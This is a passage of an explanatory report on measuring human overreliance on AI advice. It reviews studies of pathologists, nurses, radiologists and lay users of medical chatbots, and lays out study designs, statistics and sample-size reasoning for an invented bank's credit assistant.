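The AI therefore improved their estimates on average, but following it led to more clear mistakes than it corrected. Rosbach and colleagues counted clear mistakes using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 29 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants followed the AI from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct side, and in 38 they followed it from the correct side to the wrong one.

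Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. They divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate sounds low next to the other percentages in this field. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, for example, participants would have seen 140 wrong outputs, and the 38 cases would be 27% of them.

The pathologists seldom crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, but on average they moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's. Moving halfway can change the result, since a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Moving halfway can also be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates often gives a better one.

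Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent. Participants made 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But when they switched to a wrong answer under time pressure, their answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points without the countdown. Time pressure also moved participants slightly further towards the AI's estimates overall, 54% of the way instead of 48%.

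Some of the 38 harmful switches may not have been caused by the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot between pathologists, and the same pathologist may give a different answer two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the experiment, adds that participants were given no clinical background on the patients, which may have made them less careful than at work. The time pressure also came from a countdown for each image, whereas at work it usually comes from a pile of samples to finish by the end of the day.

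### Nurses and nursing students

Clinical skill gave little protection against bad AI predictions in a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025). Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI prediction of the risk as a percentage, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

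*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the study's participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The AI gave its predictions as percentages, so they ranged from accurate to misleading and can't simply be counted as right or wrong.

Performance can drop by more than 100% because the researchers compared each change in concern with the gap between participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose participants rated their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for others, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient by 3 points, their performance has dropped by 100%, and they now rate her like someone who needs no urgent care.

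The algorithm had trouble with some patients whom participants assessed easily on their own. But when participants saw misleading predictions for these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. They failed to use what they knew to detect the AI's mistakes. The notes rarely helped, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. The researchers conclude that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

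AI Frontiers calls all the participants nurses, but 97% were students, most of them undergraduates, so the study is strong evidence about people with some clinical training but weak evidence about experienced nurses. The researchers also write that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from AI mistakes. They base this on studies in general, since a comparison with only 12 licensed nurses would be very imprecise.

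### More and less experienced doctors

Several researchers have compared doctors with different levels of experience on the same task, which is better evidence about expertise than results from one group of experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

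| Radiologists' experience | Right with correct suggestion | Right with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a study that used only correct suggestions would have found that experience made little difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. The percentages don't show whether experienced radiologists noticed more mistakes, were more willing to overrule the AI, or both.

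Rosbach and colleagues found a similar tendency among pathologists, whom they sorted into four levels of experience. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each level, which implies a gap of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced. But only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners.

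The wider literature is less consistent. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. Four found that experts followed the advice less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a later version of the review, counts 10 such studies and still calls the results mixed. Four of five studies on attitudes found that experts trusted AI less or considered it less helpful. Experts may therefore say they are sceptical of AI but follow its advice anyway.

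The review also found that AI improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six, and more for experts in two. Non-experts have more room to improve, so a larger benefit doesn't prove that they rely on AI more. Most of these non-experts were doctors in training, general specialists or medical students, so the review provides very little evidence about people with no medical education.

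Following AI advice less often helps only when the advice is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* compares experts and non-experts who checked patients' images for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. In 16% of cases, examiners reached a wrong diagnosis although the AI's suggestion was correct. After a correct suggestion, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right first answer, while non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong one. Both differences were barely statistically significant (P = 0.042). If they are real, the experts had more trouble accepting good advice, and a study that measured only overreliance would have missed this.

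### Why separate studies can't isolate expertise

Many researchers have tested either experts or lay people, but differences between their results may not be due to expertise, because the tasks may also differ. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied dermatologists and got different results from an earlier study by Küper and Krämer, in which non-experts assigned pictures to art periods. The dermatologists had a medical task with much more serious consequences than the art task, so the difference in results could come from the participants' expertise, the type of task, or the stakes.

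Comparing two groups of health professionals can be just as misleading. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations. It contrasts them with the 223 dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who seldom relied on the AI. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that specialists are better at resisting bad advice, because the two groups did different tasks. The dermatologists classified images in their own field, whereas the nurses judged short descriptions of primary care patients, where the AI's mistakes may have been harder to detect.

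Even when studies seem to use the same measure, the details can differ. People who receive advice usually move about 30% of the way towards it, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while their pathologists moved 51%. That doesn't mean that pathologists defer more than other people. Rosbach and colleagues used this formula, where I is the first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one:

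reliance = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The vertical bars mean that the formula counts the size of a difference but ignores its direction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and two weeks later she settles on 30%. She has moved away from the AI, but her reliance score is still 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. The usual weight of advice would be (30 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = −0.5. Ordinary changes of mind therefore raise the reliance score, as Rosbach and colleagues partly acknowledge in discussing the formula's limits. They also fitted a statistical model that accounts for direction, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44.

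To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give both groups the same outputs, with the same mistakes, under the same conditions. They could then measure the three components separately:

1. **Accuracy without AI:** Participants answer some cases alone. These can be different cases from the AI-assisted ones, so that the request for a first answer doesn't make people more careful.
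2. **Detection:** At the end of the session, participants see new outputs, learn that some are wrong and try to find the mistakes. This has to come last because it tells people what the study is about.
3. **Willingness to overrule:** In the main task, participants use the AI as they normally would. Afterwards, the researchers ask whether anything in the output had seemed wrong, and compare the answers with what each participant did.

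Suppose experts find 80% of the mistakes when they search for them but reject only 40% of the wrong outputs in the main task. They have the knowledge to do better. If they say in interviews afterwards that they had doubts but went along with the AI, they were unwilling to overrule it. If they noticed nothing, they probably didn't look closely. People don't always remember or admit their doubts, so the interviews give only a rough answer.

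A study comparing experts with lay people would need many participants. If lay people accept 60% of the AI's mistakes and experts accept 40%, and each participant sees one mistake, researchers need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences require many more people. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to be experts. Experts may be older, busier or more used to the AI system than lay people, and these differences could also affect how much they rely on it.

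### Knowledge and reliance in finance

Researchers can, however, randomly assign knowledge. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had people who weren't financial experts invest in simulated peer-to-peer loans (loans between private individuals, made through a website) with the help of an AI assistant. Some participants, randomly chosen, also received information that experts considered important for such decisions.

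Participants with this information relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and they also trusted it less, but their investments didn't perform better overall. Knowledge can therefore reduce overreliance without improving task performance, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. The experiment only partly supports the expectation that experts can spot mistakes, because a short briefing can give people relevant facts but not a loan officer's years of practice, fixed habits and queue of applications.

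Studies of professionals are needed to find out how these affect reliance. The study of three fraud analysts can't show this, because it didn't measure overreliance or include lay people.

The results from medicine aren't a good substitute either. A credit analyst can check most of an assistant's claims against the accounts, while a radiologist judges an image largely by eye, so the analyst should find mistakes more easily if she takes the time. But she may go years without learning that an assessment was wrong, while doctors may learn of a wrong diagnosis within days, so she may keep trusting an assistant that regularly overlooks guarantees. The bank therefore can't tell from medical studies whether its analysts will accept more mistakes than doctors or fewer.

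### When students or lay people can replace professionals

A team that wants to know how often professionals accept AI mistakes has to test professionals with about the same mix of experience as the real users. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, when the AI's suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists got about 80% of the mammograms wrong and the most experienced about 55%. If a product is mainly for senior radiologists, a study with beginners would overstate their error rate on wrong suggestions by about 25 percentage points.

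The evidence doesn't justify treating students' overreliance as the worst case. The studies in the scoping review gave mixed results on whether experts follow advice less often than novices. Students in an experiment may also have more time and fewer distractions than professionals at work, so they may check more.

Students are suitable participants if they, or people at a similar level, will use the product. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more AI influence than the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they didn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. These results are useful to a medical school that plans to offer students a chatbot,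 but they don't show how many experienced doctors the same chatbot would mislead.

Lay people are poor study participants when detecting a mistake takes professional knowledge. In one experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, 46 people recruited online judged whether X-rays showed a fracture. They received advice, labelled as coming from either "AI" or "radiologists", that was right 60% of the time. Such an experiment can show whether people respond differently to the two labels. But most lay people can't check the advice against the X-ray as a radiologist would, so a hospital can't use their answers to estimate how many wrong fracture reports its radiologists would accept.

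Some mistakes don't require much professional knowledge, and the choice of participants can depend on which ones the team wants to test. For the bank's assistant, it might look like this:

| Mistake | What people need to notice it | Possible participants for early tests |
|---|---|---|
| A figure from the wrong year | the page with the right figure | lay people |
| Lease obligations missing from debt | the loan agreement, and the habit of checking its definitions | finance students |
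| A guarantee missing from a list | the notes to the accounts, and an idea of what matters to a lender | finance students |
| An unsupported reason for falling profits | a good understanding of the business and its accounts | credit analysts |

The team can check these guesses with a short test in which students and a few analysts get the same statements, the source documents and plenty of time to find the mistakes. If analysts find 90% of the mistakes and students find 85%, lack of knowledge is unlikely to distort the students' results much. If students find only 40%, the team needs different participants or different mistakes.

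Students who pass this test may be good enough for comparing two designs, but the evidence is indirect. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, both general radiologists and specialists working in their own field diagnosed more accurately with the step-by-step format than with the list of five. A ranking of designs can therefore hold across different kinds of expertise within a profession. But the two groups overlapped, and everyone in them was a fully trained radiologist. The team still has to confirm the winning design with professionals before relying on the result.

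The test also can't show whether students would overrule the assistant as readily as analysts do. Unlike students, analysts may have used it successfully for months and may have to explain to a manager why they departed from its recommendation. If the team suspects that analysts notice mistakes but let them pass, it has to study the analysts themselves.

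## What experts do in a study, and how to plan for few of them

The invented bank needs some of its credit analysts to take part in the study and others to write the cases, plant mistakes that look like the assistant's own, and judge the answers. An analyst who does any of this other work may know where the mistakes are, so she can't also be a participant. If the bank has 30 analysts and six do this work, 24 are left to take part.

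### The four roles

| Role | Product for experts | Product for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | experts who would use it | lay people who would use it |
| Writer of tasks | an expert | an expert, with a lay person checking the wording |
| Writer of mistakes | an expert working from the product's real mistakes | the same |
| Judge of answers | experts who wrote none of the material | the same |

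A study needs experts as participants when the product's users are experts. When the users are members of the public, the participants should be lay people, and experts should write and score the tasks. A doctor playing a patient is a poor substitute for a real patient because she knows which symptoms matter and will mention them to the chatbot.

The task writer should know the work firsthand. A second expert should then solve each task without knowing the intended answer. If the two answers differ, the team has to rewrite the task or accept both.

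Whoever writes the mistakes should base them on errors the product has actually made and keep the rest of the output consistent with them. Someone without credit training might change a net debt of €84 million to €48 million, and an analyst would notice at once that the ratio on the next line no longer fits. A credit specialist would instead leave out the lease obligations, as the real assistant does, and calculate the later figures from the wrong total.

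Researchers can also control how often the mistakes occur. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the researchers placed supposed AI marks on chest X-rays by hand to give them 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They told the three radiologists in the study these figures, so the radiologists had a fair idea of how far to rely on the marks.

Judges shouldn't know which participants had AI or a mitigation, and they shouldn't have written the material. An analyst who planted a mistake may find it obvious and mark participants down too harshly for missing it. She may also overlook a mistake she didn't plant, because she thinks she already knows what is wrong. If she misunderstood the loan agreement when she wrote the case, she will misunderstand it again when she scores the answers.

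The bank can recruit some of its writers and judges from outside the 30 analysts, such as retired analysts or specialists from another bank. The work requires knowledge of lending but not the habits of a current user.

### Doctors write, the public takes part

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) divided the work this way in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial of whether language models help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK, recruited on Prolific, each worked on up to two of ten invented cases. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

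The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly used a search engine or a health website. Each group completed 600 cases.

Seven doctors provided the medical knowledge. Three of them revised the cases until they all agreed on the best course of action for each. The other four, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a doctor should consider, and the researchers combined their lists. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list. A program matched the answers to the list, allowing for misspellings. It made four errors in a sample of 200 answers that people had scored by hand, so the doctors didn't have to read all 2,400 answers.

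The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to participants | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which is equivalent to an increase from 33% to about 46%.

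The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but mentioned one in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. One reason is that people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In two others, participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the one who got the right advice had said the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would know to mention this, so a study with doctors as participants would probably have missed the problem.

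Participants also failed to use correct information that the models gave them. In at least 47% of the conversations where GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included none. Some of this is underreliance, but choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Bean and colleagues don't report how often participants followed wrong advice. To measure overreliance in such a study, a team would have to label the advice in every conversation as correct or incorrect and check whether each participant acted on it.

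The reference answers have two weaknesses. A longer list of conditions is more likely to contain a match, which may have favoured the models when they answered alone. The doctors who revised the cases also set the right course of action, which no one checked independently, although the other four doctors did this for the conditions. They kept revising until the best action was clear to a professional, so the trial provides little evidence about cases where doctors would disagree. The same rules applied to people with a chatbot and to the control group, so neither weakness explains why the chatbot group did no better.

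Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would. They also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results for each case only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right action, and didn't predict how often they named a relevant condition. A team short of participants therefore can't assume that a language model will make the same mistakes as people.

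### The same arrangement for a financial adviser

Suppose the bank also offers its customers a chatbot for questions about savings and debts. Financial advisers would write the cases, plant the mistakes and set the reference answers, while customers would be the study's participants.

In one case, a customer has €6,000 in savings earning 2% a year and owes €4,000 on a credit card at 19%. The chatbot advises her to keep her savings and make only small payments on the card. If the balance stays about the same, she pays €760 in interest over a year, while the €4,000 she could have used to pay off the card earns €80. Following the advice therefore costs her about €680.

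The advisers might accept either paying off the card at once or paying off most of it and keeping a larger reserve because her job is insecure. They should put the insecure job in the case description but not tell participants to mention it, because a customer may not realise that it matters. An adviser would ask about it, and the chatbot's live replies would show whether the chatbot does too.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

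Experts often disagree about difficult cases, so one expert's opinion is a risky reference answer. At least two experts should answer each case independently, before they see the AI output. If they see it first, they may accept the AI's mistake, and researchers will then mark participants wrong for rejecting it.

The team should measure how far the experts agree before they discuss their answers. A simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two credit specialists check 100 claims in the assistant's summaries. Each marks 10 as wrong, but they have only 5 of these in common. They agree on 90% of the claims, yet each has missed half of the mistakes the other found. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

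κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each marked a random 10% of the claims, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

For ratings on a scale, such as the quality of a credit memo from 1 to 10, researchers use a different statistic. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) applies it to ratings of chatbot conversations, with about five raters for each. Some of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items, some from judges who are stricter than others, and the rest is noise. For the average of k judges:

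reliability = item variance ÷ (item variance + (judge variance + residual variance) ÷ k)

If the item variance is 1 and the other two variances add up to 1, a single judge has a reliability of 0.5. Averaging the ratings of three judges raises it to 0.75, and five to 0.83, so the first few extra judges help most. *ICCDesign* (2026) describes software for planning studies of this kind.

Agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, because they may share a misconception. Firmer evidence is a better reference where it exists. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, the reference was whether the patient turned out to have cancer within two years of the scan. The text of a loan agreement can settle a covenant check. Repayment is a poorer reference for a lending decision, because a sensible loan can still fail.

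If two experts disagree, a third can adjudicate. The adjudicator should read both answers and the reasons for them without seeing the AI output. The experts' names should also be hidden so that a senior colleague doesn't win by rank. Sometimes one expert has overlooked a fact, and there is a single right answer. If the adjudicator finds both answers defensible, the team should accept both, because forcing a choice would label some participants as overreliant for holding a view that a competent analyst shares. If experts can defend almost any answer, the team should drop the case because it can't be used to measure overreliance.

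Some mistakes also matter more than others. Bean and colleagues reported separately how often people overestimated and underestimated the urgency of a case, because the consequences differ. A team can also weight each mistake. Suppose a credit memo contains a rounding error with a weight of 1, a wrong growth rate with a weight of 3 and a missing guarantee with a weight of 10. An analyst who corrects only the guarantee leaves two of the three mistakes, or 67%, but only 4 ÷ 14 = 29% by weight. The experts must set the weights before they see any results, or they may choose ones that favour the design they like. The team should report the unweighted figure too, because the weights are a matter of opinion.

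Medical researchers commonly keep the people who set the reference answers separate from the participants. In *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Computational Tomographic Detection of Lung Nodules*, three specialists with at least 15 years of practice decided which scans showed nodules, and eight other doctors then read the scans. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* likewise excluded the radiologists who had set the reference answers from taking part. The bank can do the same with its six remaining analysts: two write the cases and mistakes, three set the reference answers and score the results, and one settles disagreements.

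### Using each expert several times

With 24 participants, the bank can't put half of them in a control group and expect a precise result. Radiology studies also have few experts to draw on, so they usually have each participant, called a reader, interpret many cases both with and without the new tool. Each reader is compared with herself, so the result doesn't depend on which group got the better readers.

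The order of the two conditions has to be balanced. The team divides the cases into two sets and the experts into two groups:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 12 experts | set A with AI, set B without | set A without AI, set B with |
| 12 experts | set A without AI, set B with | set A with AI, set B without |

If all participants complete the conditions in the same order, a difference between the conditions may come from practice. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, three radiologists read every scan without AI first and with AI a month later. Any improvement might have come from getting used to the task.

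The gap between sessions gives readers time to forget the cases. The gap is often at least a month, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Gallas (2006), in *Reader Studies*, advises making it as long as possible, presenting the cases in random order, and training readers beforehand so that they don't learn the task during the test.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* studied overreliance in nine readers with different levels of experience. They looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels, in two sets of scans. In each session they had AI for one set but not the other, and the sessions were an average of 45 days apart. Both sets included scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The readers didn't know the study's design, and they first saw five examples of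 correct AI findings to build their trust.

In a study of overreliance, the session without AI also records the expert's own answer to the same case, so she doesn't have to give one just before seeing the AI's.

A team with few experts should also choose its cases carefully. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, five doctors read 250 cases, more than half of them chosen because the stroke was hard to see. The researchers sampled the cases so that the AI was about as accurate on them as on the whole collection. Otherwise the doctors would have seen the AI perform better or worse than it usually does.

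Reader studies suit short tasks. An analyst could do several covenant checks in an afternoon, but a credit memo takes 30 minutes, and she may well remember the company a month later. For memos, a safer design gives each analyst different companies in the two conditions and rotates them so that every company appears equally often with and without AI. Seeing several mistakes may also change how carefully an analyst checks the next output.

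### More experts or more cases

The average result of a reader study is uncertain because experts differ in how easily they accept mistakes and some mistakes are harder to notice than others. There is also residual variation, for instance when an analyst who is usually careful overlooks one particular guarantee. If R readers all see the same C cases, the variance of the average is:

variance = reader variance ÷ R + case variance ÷ C + residual variance ÷ (R × C)

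*Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) gives a longer version that treats diseased and healthy patients separately. Adding readers reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one, so a study with very few cases stays imprecise however many readers take part.

Suppose the bank measures the share of mistakes its analysts accept, and assumes variances of 0.02 for analysts, 0.03 for cases and 0.20 for the remaining variation. With 24 analysts and 20 cases, the variance is 0.00083 + 0.00150 + 0.00042 = 0.00275. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.052, so a measured overreliance of 40% would have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

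| Analysts | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 0.052 |
| 48 | 20 | 0.046 |
| 24 | 40 | 0.042 |
| 24, in four groups of 6 | 80, with 20 for each group | 0.040 |

Doubling the cases helps more than doubling the analysts here, because cases vary more and there are fewer of them. Even with unlimited analysts, the standard error with 20 cases would be about 0.039. Only cases with a wrong output count in this calculation. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, each analyst has to see 80 cases to judge 20 mistakes, which is realistic only for short tasks.

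The last row shows what Gallas calls a split-plot design. Each analyst does as much work as in the first row, but each group sees different cases, so the study covers four times as many. This design was even more precise than doubling everyone's workload. But experts have to write 80 cases and agree on the answers, which may take more of their time than the bank saves.

Gallas's main example is VIPER, a study of two kinds of mammography in which 20 readers worked in four groups. In one part of the study, the standard error for how well readers distinguished cancer from other cases was 0.023, with 3,480 readings. Gallas compares this with a standard error of 0.041, with 8,700 readings, for a design in which every reader sees every case. VIPER also made recruitment easier by letting radiologists take part in several of its five sub-studies, as long as they saw different cases each time, so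 42 people filled 100 places.

Researchers disagree about whether to add people or cases. In simulations for *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), adding items often helped more than adding participants, and one test with 20 items had less than a 60% chance of detecting the effect even with 96 people. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people helps more than adding trials. Both results are consistent with the formula. Adding cases helps more when there are few of them and they vary a lot, while adding people helps more when people are the larger source of variation. A pilot can give the bank a rough idea of which applies to its analysts.

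The analysis also has to account for variation among both participants and cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that researchers often average each participant's answers and then ignore differences between cases. In the bank's example, this would give a standard error of 0.035 instead of 0.052, making the result look much more certain than it is. When the bank compares two designs on the same people and cases, general differences in skill and difficulty cancel out. The effect of the design can still vary from one analyst or case to another, and a pilot should measure that variation too.

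When a study has too few experts, adding cases doesn't help much. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four experts, and preferably more, for conclusions that apply beyond the people in the study. In their example, six experts need 170 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a certain difference and five need 213, but with three experts even 2,000 cases aren't enough. A team with fewer than four experts can still analyse the results, but its conclusions apply only to those experts. Hillis and Schartz consider this a useful first step when nobody has studied the question before.

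### When a few interviews are enough

Interviews with about five experts can answer questions that don't require a measured rate, such as what they use the product for, how they check its output, whether a planted mistake looks believable and why someone accepted it. If a third of analysts never open the notes to the accounts, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five will mention or show this. For a habit shared by one analyst in ten, the chance is only 41%, so five interviews can easily miss rare problems.

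The interviewer should let the analyst finish a task in silence before asking about it. The interviewer can then go through the output claim by claim and ask which claims the analyst checked, and what would have made the analyst doubt the others.

A single session can also justify a change. If an experienced analyst overlooks a missing guarantee because the source link opens the wrong page, the team should fix the link without waiting for a larger study. But interviews can't show how common a mistake is or which of two designs is better. If two of five analysts accept a wrong answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all analysts who would accept it is about 5% to 85%.

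## Testing one mistake or several

The bank has to decide how many wrong outputs each participant will see, whether it tests 24 analysts or a few hundred finance students. Showing each person one mistake is closest to what happens with a good product. Showing several gives the team more data and lets it compare different kinds of mistakes, but it may also teach participants to look for them.

### The case for a single mistake

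People who use a reliable assistant may read dozens of correct outputs before one contains a mistake, without any warning that it needs checking. A study can imitate this by planting one mistake among several correct outputs. Participants accept or reject it before they have any reason to suspect the output, so their decisions depend on the habits they brought to the session.

This matters most for rare, serious failures. Say the bank wants to know whether an analyst would notice that the assistant has left a guarantee off its list. If she finds the omission in the first list, she will search the notes for omissions in the second. The team then learns how well she searches when she knows what to look for, which is useful but doesn't show whether she would notice an omission she wasn't expecting.

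Testing one mistake per person gives an imprecise estimate of how often people accept it, because each person contributes a single yes or no. If 60 people take part and half accept the mistake, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) = 0.127, or about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. The result also applies to only one mistake. The team could divide five different mistakes among the participants, but then only 12 people would see each.

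### What more mistakes add

If each of the 60 people sees five mistakes, the team gets 300 decisions. They are worth less than 300 decisions from 300 people, because a careful person tends to catch most mistakes and a hurried one tends to miss most. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures how similar one person's decisions are. For n people who each see m mistakes:

equivalent number of independent decisions = n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

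With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 decisions give about as much information as 300 ÷ 2.2 = 136 independent ones, and the margin of error falls to about 8 points.

| Mistakes per person | Decisions | Equivalent independent decisions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 12.7 points |
| 2 | 120 | 92 | 10.2 points |
| 5 | 300 | 136 | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 600 | 162 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 1,200 | 179 | 7.3 points |

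Most of the gain comes from the first few mistakes. Even with an unlimited number of mistakes per participant, the margin of error would stay near 7 points, whereas doubling the participants to 120 with five mistakes each would reduce it to about 6. These margins apply only to the mistakes in the study, and predictions of how people will treat other mistakes are less certain.

Several mistakes also let the team cover different kinds, which people notice in different ways:

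| Kind of mistake | Example from the bank's assistant | How an analyst could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | revenue grew by 12%, when it grew by 2% | compare the figure with the accounts |
| Omission | a guarantee is missing from the list | read the notes herself |
| Wrong source | a subsidiary's debt, presented as the whole group's | open the source and see whose accounts they are |
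| Correct answer to the wrong question | the debt ratio for June, when she asked about December | compare the answer with her request |

A judge who only checks facts will wrongly mark the last kind as correct, because every sentence in the answer is true.

As with common and rare tasks, the team should report each kind separately and prepare several examples of each.

### When one mistake gives away the next

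The margin of 8 points is correct only if catching one mistake doesn't change a person's chance of catching the next. But an analyst who finds a wrong figure in the second summary will probably read the third more carefully. This carry-over can add more error to the result than the extra data removes.

If people accept half of the mistakes until they catch one, and a fifth after that, then as a group they accept 50% of the first mistakes, 35% of the second and 22% of the fifth. The team would report the average over all five, 32%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, although people who haven't yet caught a mistake accept 50%.

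Experimental evidence suggests that people react to earlier errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

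The effect was real but modest, with bids falling by 6 cents. Someone who expected the same error rate to continue, and had no doubts about her own instructions to the tool, would have valued each attempt at 45, 35 or 25 cents depending on that rate, a range of 20 cents. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool rather than acceptance of wrong output, and participants saw a summary of the errors. In a study of overreliance, people know only about the mistakes they catch, so carry-over will be uneven, because careful participants will become more careful while the others may notice nothing.

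Researchers have several ways to limit carry-over or allow for it:

- **Random order.** If each participant sees the mistakes in a different random order, no kind always comes last, when people are most alert. The comparison between kinds is then fair, but the average is still too low.
- **A separate result for the first mistake.** Earlier mistakes can't have influenced this decision. The margin is 13 points again, and with five kinds in random order each comes first for only about 12 people. The team can use the first mistakes to estimate the rate and all of them to compare kinds.
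- **Correct outputs in between.** These give people time to relax, and the team needs them anyway to measure underreliance. If participants reject more correct outputs after the first mistake than before it, they are probably on guard.
- **No feedback until the end.** Anthis and colleagues didn't show participants the results of their own attempts until the study was over, so that they wouldn't learn from them.

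To measure carry-over from one mistake to the next, a study can show a random half of the participants an obvious mistake early on and the other half the correct version of the same output. If the first half catches more of the later mistakes, the early one made them more careful. Comparing people who caught the first mistake with people who missed it is a weaker test, because those who caught it were probably more careful from the start.

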